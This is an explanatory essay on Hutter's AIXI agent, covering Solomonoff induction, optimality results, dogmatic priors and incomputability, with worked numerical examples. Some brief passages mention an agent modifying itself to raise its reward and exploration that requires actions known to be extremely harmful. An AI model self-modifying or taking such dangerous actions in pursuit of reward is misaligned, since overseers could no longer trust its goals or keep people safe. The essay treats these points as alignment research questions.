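# AIXI, the cost of universal induction, and whether reflection or inference matters more for building a safe agent

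## What do inference and reflection mean here?

AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It describes a learner that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, weighs every computer program that could have produced its observations, and picks the actions that should bring it the most reward. No computer can run it. Researchers use it partly as a standard for judging real learning systems and partly as a contrast to them, because it leaves out problems that any agent running on actual hardware would face.

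Inference means making predictions from evidence. Reflection means an agent's reasoning about its own computation, its place in the world and changed versions of itself. AIXI has perfect but incomputable inference and very little reflection.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. They exchange nothing else, and the agent never sees the environment's inner workings, though it can use everything it has done and observed since the start. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game in which the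 reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times, so the agent plays the whole game before it gets any sign of how well it did.

The agent acts to maximize its total reward over some stretch of the future, and the length of that stretch is its horizon. In the simplest version of AIXI, the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles, and in cycle k it acts to maximize the sum r_k + ... + r_m.

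An agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it has to work with expected reward, which is the sum of the possible total rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a left button gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while a right button gives nothing now and has an even chance of giving 3 in the next cycle. An agent with a horizon of one cycle presses left, because it expects 1 from the left button and 0 from the right. An agent with a horizon of two cycles presses right, because the right button's expected reward is then ½ × 3 = 1.5, while the left button's is still 1.

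The agent usually has to work out the probabilities from experience. If it knew them all, only arithmetic would remain, though possibly a lot of it.

### Inference, from Bayes' rule to programs

On the way to work someone passes an apartment block and sees police cars and an ambulance outside. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use this scene to introduce reasoning from evidence. A break-in, a murder and a drug bust all come to mind, and they do not all seem equally likely. So the passer-by has some evidence, a list of candidate explanations (hypotheses), and a sense of how plausible each one was beforehand (its prior probability). Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior probability, the plausibility of a hypothesis H once the evidence x is in:

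P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

Here P(x | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if H is true. P(x) is the overall chance of the evidence, which comes from adding up P(x | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis on the list. With some invented numbers, suppose the passer-by notices the police cars first and the ambulance a moment later:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of an ambulance | Prior × chance | Posterior |
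| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2/7 |
| Drug bust | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 2/7 |
| Murder | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 3/7 |

The products add up to 0.21, and dividing each by 0.21 gives the last column. Murder was the least likely explanation before the ambulance and is now the most likely.

Prediction takes one more step, which is to average over the possible explanations. Suppose the chance that the street will still be closed this evening is 10% after a break-in or a drug bust and 80% after a murder. Weighting each figure by the posterior probability of its explanation gives an average of 40%. The passer-by can make this prediction without settling what happened. Rathmanner and Hutter make the general point that an agent can predict well without first identifying the true explanation.

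Bayes' rule needs a list of hypotheses and their priors, but it cannot supply either. If a film crew is shooting a police drama and that hypothesis isn't on the list, no amount of evidence will add it. Poor priors do less lasting harm, since their influence tends to fade as evidence accumulates, but early predictions depend heavily on them. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the Bayesian framework has no rigorous general method for choosing either the hypotheses or the priors. Their answer, universal induction, takes both from the theory of computation. The hypotheses are computer programs, and shorter programs get larger priors.

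A program in this sense is a finite list of exact instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows such instructions. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time before moving to a neighbouring one, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow. The thesis is not a theorem, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to make it precise has led to the same class of solvable problems.

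A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it, much as one laptop can run any software. Unlike a laptop, it has unlimited memory. This makes it possible to write every hypothesis in one common language, as a program that prints the observations to expect. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that such programs cover essentially every environment scientists have encountered, since scientific models consist of exact rules. They account for the randomness in quantum mechanics by giving the machine a source of random input. It is still an assumption that the world really is of this kind, though a very broad one.

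To prefer simple programs one needs a measure of simplicity. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed one in 1965, and it now carries his name. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of symbols x and a universal machine U:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) among all programs p for which U(p) = x

Compare two strings of 24 digits:

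292929292929292929292929

407318825569013647752981

A program can produce the upper string by printing "29" twelve times. The lower one has no obvious pattern, so a program would probably have to contain it in full. The saving is small for strings this short, but it grows with length. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which any program that prints it has to contain in full. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" doesn't specify which number to print, because it describes a vast number of them. The first thousand digits of π look patternless, but a short program can generate them.

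The measure depends somewhat on the choice of universal machine. A translator program can convert everything written for one machine into code for another, so the two complexities of a string differ by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every string. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter for short ones, and one can always contrive a machine on which a particular complicated string has a tiny program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and assume a "natural" one instead, but they admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

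Ray Solomonoff brought program length into the theory of prediction in 1964, a year before Kolmogorov's paper. His *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined this scheme with decision theory so that the predictor could also act. He said the major drawback was that the result is incomputable. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the combined theory at length.

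None of this includes the computation that inference takes. The passer-by thought of only three of the practically endless possible explanations and had a usable prediction within seconds. For an agent that someone has to build, good inference means predicting well with limited computation.

### Reflection, and its two halves

Everyday reflection can draw on different abilities. A woman who knows that she switches off her alarm without waking up puts the clock on the far side of the bedroom. This requires a model of the world that includes her as one more object, with habits she can predict and plan around. On her way to a party, the same woman gives her car keys to a friend because she expects to be a poor judge of her own driving by midnight. Here she has to make a judgement about a changed version of herself, and in particular about whether to let that version decide.

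The keys are the easier judgement because the later self is plainly less competent. A student who enters medical school will come out with opinions that she cannot check today. If she enrolls, she is trusting a later self who will know more than she does and may also care about different things. An agent that could rewrite its own program or build a successor would be in the same position.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of these problems, introduces them through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of parts. She is also smaller than it, so she cannot hold a complete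 and accurate model of it. And she can change herself, which raises the question of how she could be sure that a change helps, or that it leaves her goals alone.

AIXI, like Alexei, is what the survey calls a "dualistic" agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world that contains AIXI.

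The border between inference and reflection is blurry in places. A robot can learn about its own battery or a scratch on its camera lens from observations, just as it learns about the weather. Reflection becomes a separate problem when an agent has to predict the same computation it is using to make the prediction. Emmy's choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. If she could work out in advance that she will turn left, it becomes unclear what it means for her to ask what would happen if she turned right. Alexei does not have this difficulty, because the game is a function from button presses to pictures and he can consider any button.

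Hutter has touched on reflection under the name of self-awareness. He suggests that, technically, self-awareness might require only that an agent have a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, and be able to use that model. He asks whether AIXI is self-aware in this sense but does not answer. He also expects that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably improve itself, since improvement raises reward, but he lists this among conjectures about questions he describes as largely unexplored. He does not explain how the robot would tell a good modification from a bad one.

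Researchers tend to keep the two halves of reflection apart. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's account of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical agenda, has one heading for realistic world-models and another for "Vingean reflection", the problem of reasoning about and trusting agents much smarter than oneself. The survey *Embedded Agency* makes a similar division within a longer list of categories, which it describes as overlapping. Its "embedded world-models" category concerns models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, and "robust delegation" concerns handing one's goals to a more intelligent successor. One known difficulty with delegation is that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits an agent's ability to trust a successor on the basis of proofs.

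Separating inference from reflection is useful because progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on the other. A robot might predict to the minute when its battery will fail and still have no way to judge whether a software update would change its goals.

AIXI shows what perfect inference would do, but not how to do it with the computing power anyone could have. Its definition also has no place for an agent that is itself a physical computation, as every agent people can build will be. Filling either gap might help people build a capable agent, and might also make that agent easier to understand and trust. But the gap that matters more for building such an agent may not be the one that matters more for making it safe.

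## How does AIXI predict and choose?

AIXI predicts with Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes' rule to every program that a universal Turing machine can run. It then picks the action that brings the most reward on average across the programs that still fit its experience. The full calculation covers infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it works.

### Predicting with programs

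Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A 3-bit program gets 1/8, a 4-bit program gets 1/16, and a 100-bit program gets almost nothing. This assignment of weights is the universal prior. In his lectures on *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter explains it with coin flips. If someone writes the machine's input by flipping a fair coin for each bit, a particular 3-bit program comes up one time in eight. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine, running on such random input, prints something that begins with x:

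M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Because the input is random, a program can also describe a chance process, so "a coin that lands heads 70% of the time" and "the digits of π" are both valid hypotheses.

When data arrives, the predictor deletes every program that contradicts it and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The probability of a symbol coming next is then the total weight of the surviving programs that print it next. Suppose there are only three programs and the data so far is "00":

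| Length | Output | Starting weight | Share before any data | Share after "00" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 000000... | 1/8 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| 5 bits | 010101... | 1/32 | 2/11 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 001001... | 1/64 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

All three programs print 0 first, so the first symbol rules none of them out. The second symbol rules out the 5-bit program. The other two have weights 1/8 and 1/64, which add up to 9/64. Dividing each weight by that total gives probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, so the predictor assigns probability 8/9 to another 0. If a 1 comes instead, only the 6-bit program is left, and the predictor assigns probability 1 to every later symbol that program prints. If all programs were included, the predictor would never reach probability 1, because infinitely many programs agree with any finite data.

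Deleting and rescaling amount to a single division, M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x), where xy is the string x followed by y. Here M(000) is 8/64 and M(00) is 9/64, so M(0 | 00) is again 8/9.

The weights of the two remaining programs have a ratio of 8 to 1 both before and after the deletion. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives this from a requirement that the agent be consistent over time. If a program's output agrees with a new observation, that observation should not change the agent's choice of that program. So a long program can come to outweigh a short one only if the data contradicts the short one or, where the programs involve randomness, if the data was less probable under the short one than under the long one.

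This is also how Solomonoff induction handles a well-known puzzle that Hutter uses in his lectures. The emeralds found so far fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if found before some future date and blue if found later. It keeps both hypotheses, but a program for the second normally has to contain the date and the second colour, and each extra bit of length halves its weight.

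### How much data does it need?

Suppose a deterministic program produces a binary sequence, and the predictor always picks the symbol with the most weight behind it. When the predictor is wrong, the new symbol rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight, so the total at least halves. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the program that produces the data, which is 2^(−K) if that program is K bits long. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is. If the true sequence in the example is 001001..., the limit is six errors, and the predictor makes one, at the third symbol.

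For random sources, counting errors makes less sense, since nobody can call coin flips correctly. The natural measure is the distance between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squares of these distances have a finite expected total:

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

Here μ is the true distribution and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The bound holds up to a fixed constant. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large because they add the squared errors on both possible next bits, which are equal when the two predictions sum to 1. If the shortest program for the true distribution is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347. A prediction off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total squared error, so the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average over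 an infinite sequence.

The ln 2 comes from the prior. The proof in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* starts from the fact that the mixture of all hypotheses gives any string at least its probability under the true distribution, multiplied by that distribution's prior weight. The total error therefore can't exceed a quantity that grows with the natural logarithm of 1 over that weight, which is K × ln 2 when the weight is 2^(−K).

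The proof assumes little beyond the existence of a program that computes the true distribution. Without such a program, none of the hypotheses is correct and the proof does not apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bayesian predictions of this kind converge even when the future differs from the past, whereas standard reinforcement learning often assumes that the environment's rules stay the same.

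The bound is weak for complicated sources. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter calls it the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity, and both conditions matter. If the shortest program for an environment is a megabyte (8 million bits) long, the bound on total squared error is about 2.8 million, which guarantees nothing for a sequence of a million bits.

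The bound also covers only the error the predictor makes as it learns from data. It doesn't account for the computation behind each prediction, which no computer could do in full.

### From prediction to action

Some decisions require only a good prediction. In an example from Hutter's lectures, someone has to take either an umbrella or sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. If 0 stands for sun and 1 for rain, the three-program predictor gives rain a probability of 1/9 after two sunny days. The expected loss is about 0.12 for the umbrella and 0.11 for the sunglasses, so the sunglasses are slightly better.

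The weather doesn't depend on what the person carries, so they can decide each day separately. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a thesis that Hutter supervised, gives the movements of the planets and the stock market, for an investor too small to move it, as other examples of such passive prediction. But a chess player has to plan, because each move changes what the player will see later, and a move that loses a piece now may win the game.

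Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gets to AIXI in two stages. He first assumes that the agent knows the probabilities governing its environment, in which case the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any history.) He then replaces the known probabilities with a universal mixture, in which each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. With e_i for the observation and reward in cycle i, the action that AIXI takes in cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles is:

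a_k = argmax over a_k, Σ over e_k, max over a_(k+1), Σ over e_(k+1), ..., max over a_m, Σ over e_m of [ (r_k + ... + r_m) × Σ 2^(−length(q)) ]

The last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a_1...a_m) = e_1...e_m, meaning that q outputs exactly those observations and rewards when given those actions.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with one possible history of the agent that specifies every action and observation from the first cycle to the last. The sum on the far right is the total weight of the programs that fit this history. The part up to cycle k has already happened, so programs that contradict it add nothing to the sum, which is the deletion step of Solomonoff induction. The expression in round brackets is the reward still to come in this history.

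The remaining sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's life. The sum over e_m averages over what the environment might return in the last cycle, and the maximum over a_m picks the best last action for each situation the agent could be in by then. The next sum and maximum do the same for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The "argmax" returns the best action rather than its value. The weights don't need rescaling, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which action is best.

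Each later maximum comes after the sum over earlier observations, so the agent can change its plan based on what it observes. The two programs remaining in the earlier example can serve as environments. The 3-bit program is environment A, with probability 8/9, and the 6-bit program is environment B, with probability 1/9. The agent has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.2, while the right button gives 1 per step in B and nothing in A.

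| Steps left | Expected total, left first | Expected total, right first | AIXI's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | left |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | either |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | right |

With one step remaining, pressing the right button has an expected reward of 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11, which is less than the 0.2 from pressing left. With two steps remaining, the agent gives up 0.2 by pressing right if it is in A, but it finds out immediately which environment it is in. In B, it presses right again and gets 2 in total. In A, it switches to the left button and gets 0.2 in total. The average is 1/9 × 2 + 8/9 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as pressing left twice. With three steps remaining, the agent has more time to use what it learns, and the average is 1/9 × 3 + 8/9 × 0.4, or about 0.69, compared with 0.6 for pressing left three times.

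An agent that thinks the right-hand button probably gives no reward will still try it if enough time remains. Hutter didn't have to add a curiosity bonus for exploration, because the planning sum already includes the rewards the agent could get later by using what it learns.

### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

Hutter claimed in 2003 that there are strong arguments for AIXI being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, so AIXI is the best in that sense. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI this way, as the optimal policy in the mixture of environments. But the expected reward is an average over environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and the agent acts in only one environment. In the example with three steps left, pressing right is the optimal choice even if the environment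 turns out to be A, where it loses 0.2.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't involve the agent's prior, so Pareto optimality looks like a more objective guarantee. Legg counted AIXI's Pareto optimality among the strongest known results for a completely general agent.

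Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. A policy P is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a policy Q does better than P somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. A short program can replay that history and then give a reward of 1 forever for P's action and 0 forever for any other. P does better than Q in that environment, so Q doesn't do at least as well as P everywhere. An agent that always presses the left button is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

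*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that universal prediction is Pareto optimal too, but Solomonoff's bound also shows that the predictor learns. An equivalent for AIXI would be a proof that it eventually acts as well as possible in any computable environment. No agent can do this if "as well as possible" means as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. In one environment, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right button first gives 0 forever. Another environment swaps these rewards. Whichever button the agent presses first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments.

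Under a weaker standard, the agent only has to eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI can fall short of the best behaviour, and Leike and Hutter cite his work as proof that AIXI doesn't meet even this standard in all computable environments. Kim and Lee cite a more general theorem from 2011. For any agent that never acts at random, in some environments its expected future reward doesn't settle within a quarter of the reward scale of the best it could still get. Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, acts at random in a fixed fraction of cycles and can get as close to the best as its designers like, provided its hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards its own behaviour will bring.

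Leike and Hutter point out that, oddly, an agent can meet the weaker standard by walking into a trap. Once it is stuck where every action brings almost no reward, it is doing as well as any agent could from there.

Better guarantees exist for narrower classes of environments. One such class is Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, where the agent can always get back to every state. The agent can recover from any mistake in these environments, and Bayesian agents learn to act optimally provided they look further and further ahead.

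### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also studied how a badly chosen prior affects AIXI. A prior is universal if it gives every computable environment a positive weight. This definition doesn't fix how large each weight is, so a prior can be universal and still be a bad choice.

We can add a third environment, H, to the two-button example. H gives a reward of 0.2 for the left button, but if the agent ever presses right, H gives no reward for the rest of the agent's life. If H has 99% of the weight and A and B share the remaining 1%, pressing right is worth at most 0.01 per step on average, while pressing left is worth 0.2. AIXI therefore presses left, however long its lifetime. Since all three environments give the same reward for the left button, its observations never change the weights. If AIXI is in B, it never learns that the right button would give five times the reward.

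The general construction works for any policy that a program can carry out. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε can be arbitrarily small. After rescaling, the chance that a departure leads anywhere other than this "hell" is ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Rewards are averages between 0 and 1, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so. They call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy as if it were dogma.

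In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss, because it expects to lose later rewards if it deviates. An agent with a horizon of one step still predicts properly because it doesn't consider later rewards.

Changing the universal machine is enough to produce such priors, even with an ordinary definition of simplicity. Sunehag and Hutter show how the choice of language affects a prior, using the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the two fruits, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each item has its own one-letter code, all three get 1/3. Similarly, on a machine where H has a one-bit program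 and all other programs are five bits longer than before, H has about 99% of the weight.

A predictor soon recovers from a bad choice of universal Turing machine, because the limit on its errors rises only by the length of a translator program. Leike and Hutter show that there can be no equivalent theorem for AIXI, which may never recover. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. So AIXI can be wrong forever about what other actions would have brought, even though it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly.

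They give a second example, the indifference prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Their machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key, one bit per cycle. When the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other possible action before passing it to the rest of the program. Since all keys are equally likely, both actions lead to the same mix of outcomes in every cycle, and AIXI has no reason to prefer either one. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that keeps AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

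Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that with different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no nontrivial and objective optimality result for it remains.

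### Contrived priors and reasonable caution

Defenders of AIXI reply that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the result, some commenters expected that an ordinary programming language that wasn't picked to cause the problem would avoid it, though one granted that this was an instinct and not a proof.

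The instinct is hard to turn into a rule. Requiring that the agent's machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one would not exclude a dogmatic machine with a simple policy. With ε at 0.01, a program from the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, and the translation in the other direction is also short. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to settle that. He let machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for the long-run average, but found that none exists.

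Another part of the defence is that the agent behaves sensibly, given what it believes. Someone who is 99% sure that a button leads to permanent misery should not press it. On this view the fault lies in the belief, and any agent that starts with beliefs could hold the same one. Leike and Hutter's proof supports this, since it applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general. The defence seems right, but it makes a large concession. Hutter presented AIXI as unbiased and free of adjustable parameters, while the defence treats the choice of machine as a parameter that carries knowledge about the world and that someone has to set well.

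Someone outside the agent might also be able to correct a bad prior. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls. In the two-button example, forcing a single press of the right button would be enough if the environment is B. The press gives a reward of 1, which contradicts both A and H, so AIXI presses right from then on. But the operator has to know which action to force. Another commenter imagined a prior with a large weight on a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase could safely rule out that world.

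Leike and Hutter's preferred remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. They mention Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent that explores enough to approach the best available reward, on average over time, whichever machine it uses. They also warn that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The LessWrong discussion includes an argument that no fixed amount of exploration could be right for every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, but an agent that explores on principle would run it regardless.

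## Why is AIXI's inference out of reach of any computer?

AIXI is out of reach for two reasons. It is incomputable, so no program that always finishes can produce its exact predictions or choices. Limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers would make it computable but still intractable, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to run. Incomputability is the better-known problem, but it is less serious because an agent that settles for approximate answers can largely avoid it. Searching through the programs would still take too much computation.

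### The halting problem and the universal prior

The universal prior M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, where each program has weight 2^(−length). The obvious way to calculate it is to run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight to a running total when it finishes printing x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this procedure to show that M can be approximated from below, since the total never falls and, given enough time, gets as close to M(x) as anyone likes. But nobody can tell how close the total is at any given moment.

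Extending the earlier example with three programs shows why. After the data "00", two programs were left, a 3-bit program that prints 0 next and a 6-bit program that prints 1. Suppose there is also a 4-bit program that prints "00" and then looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it prints a 1. Otherwise it searches forever and prints nothing more. The weights of the three programs are 8/64, 1/64 and 4/64, so M(00) is 13/64. M(001) is 5/64 if the conjecture is false and 1/64 if it is true. The running total for M(001) soon reaches 1/64, but however long it stays there, it could still rise to 5/64.

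A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle this case, but no method settles every such case. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that applies the checker to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program.

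A method that could bound the error in an estimate of M(x) could also be used to check whether any given program finishes. Suppose it could certify when the running total is less than 2^(−n) below M(x). Any program of n bits or fewer that has not printed x by then never will, because printing x would add at least 2^(−n) to the total. To check whether another program finishes, one could modify it to print x only at the end, choose n to be at least the modified program's length, wait for the certificate, and see whether the program has printed x.

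Leike and Hutter also give a proof that doesn't involve halting. If a program could compute M, a second program could use it to print an adversarial sequence, which continues with 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and with 1 otherwise. If the second program is 500 bits long, M must give its output a probability of at least 2^(−500). But each symbol has a probability of at most one half, so the first 501 symbols together have a probability of at most 2^(−501), which is a contradiction. Solomonoff induction can learn every computable sequence only because it is not itself computable. If it were, the sequence built to defeat its predictions would also be computable, and it would have to learn that sequence too.

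### How incomputable is AIXI?

Logicians rank incomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the statement of the problem. To ask whether a program finishes is to ask whether there is a step at which it stops. Running the program can confirm that it finishes, but not that it never will. To ask whether a program goes on printing forever is to ask whether, for every n, there is a step at which it prints its nth symbol. Running the program can't confirm either answer. Each level of the hierarchy corresponds to a Turing machine that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions about the machines one level down.

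The important boundary on this scale, for practical purposes, is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if the program gives no signal when they have. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal for a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because ordinary machines cannot approach anything above that level, which would make the ideal useless for guiding practical research.

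Solomonoff induction meets this standard. Each prediction is a ratio, M(xy)/M(x), and the estimates of M(xy) and M(x) both settle, so the estimate of the prediction settles too. It can rise and fall along the way. In the Goldbach example, the estimated probability of a 1 after "00" is 1/9 until the 4-bit program has printed its two zeros, then drops to 1/13. It would jump to 5/13 if a counterexample turned up.

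If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the probabilities of 0 and 1 in this example are 8/13 and 1/13, which add to only 9/13. The other 4/13 is the probability that no further bit is printed. Solomonoff's correction scales the two numbers to 8/9 and 1/9, and the result is still limit computable. Another correction throws out every program that does not keep printing forever. Leike and Hutter prove that the resulting prior is not limit computable, at least on some universal machines, because finding the programs to throw out means answering a "for every n" question about each program.

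They first prove that AIXI itself is incomputable, whichever universal machine defines it. The proof uses an adversarial environment in place of an adversarial sequence. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then some computable environment runs that program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects from following that policy falls towards 0. But AIXI gives the adversarial environment some positive weight, so the reward it expects from departing is at least that weight. AIXI would therefore eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

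Two further features of AIXI can push it beyond limit computability. One is the possibility of ties between actions. In the two-button example with two steps left, each button was worth exactly 0.4. An algorithm that can only estimate these values might switch forever between ranking the left button higher and ranking the right button higher. Either button would do, but establishing that two values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two different values. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best doesn't need to know whether there is a tie.

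The other feature is an infinite horizon. For that case, Hutter's original definition of an action's value counts only histories that continue forever. AIXI's hypotheses include environments that may stop, like the 4-bit program above, so the definition again depends on which programs go on forever. It can also produce strange choices. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further reward. An agent using the original definition takes the tiny reward, because the history with the larger one ends. Leike and Hutter propose a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives.

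| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Not limit computable, at most two levels above | Not limit computable, at most one level above |
| Infinite horizon, recursive definition | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

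The best-known conclusion, that AIXI is not limit computable, therefore needs some qualification. The 2015 paper proves it only for the middle row, and only for universal machines constructed for the purpose. The exactly optimal versions in the other two rows are incomputable, but the paper leaves open whether they are limit computable. A later journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), includes both the negative result and the positive result that versions within ε of optimal can be limit computable.

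The agent loses little by accepting a margin of error. Leike and Hutter note that ε can even shrink to zero over the agent's life at any computable rate. They also show that if an agent already knew its environment, and that environment never stopped, a program that always finishes could choose actions within ε of the best. Planning in a known environment therefore takes only a finite calculation if a small error is allowed, so AIXI is incomputable mainly because of its inference.

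Being computable in the limit doesn't make this version of AIXI usable. No computable formula gives the time its guesses take to settle. If one did, someone could wait that long and have a computable AIXI. A designer who wants answers by a deadline has to limit the programs the agent considers.

### The price of searching through programs

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found an efficient way to share time among programs in the 1970s. His method, Levin search, applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as factoring a large number. As Hutter (2002) describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of length l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time, and checks everything they print. A 10-bit program gets about one step in a thousand, and a 20-bit program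 about one in a million. If some program of length l finds and checks a solution in T steps, Levin search finds one within 2^l × T steps.

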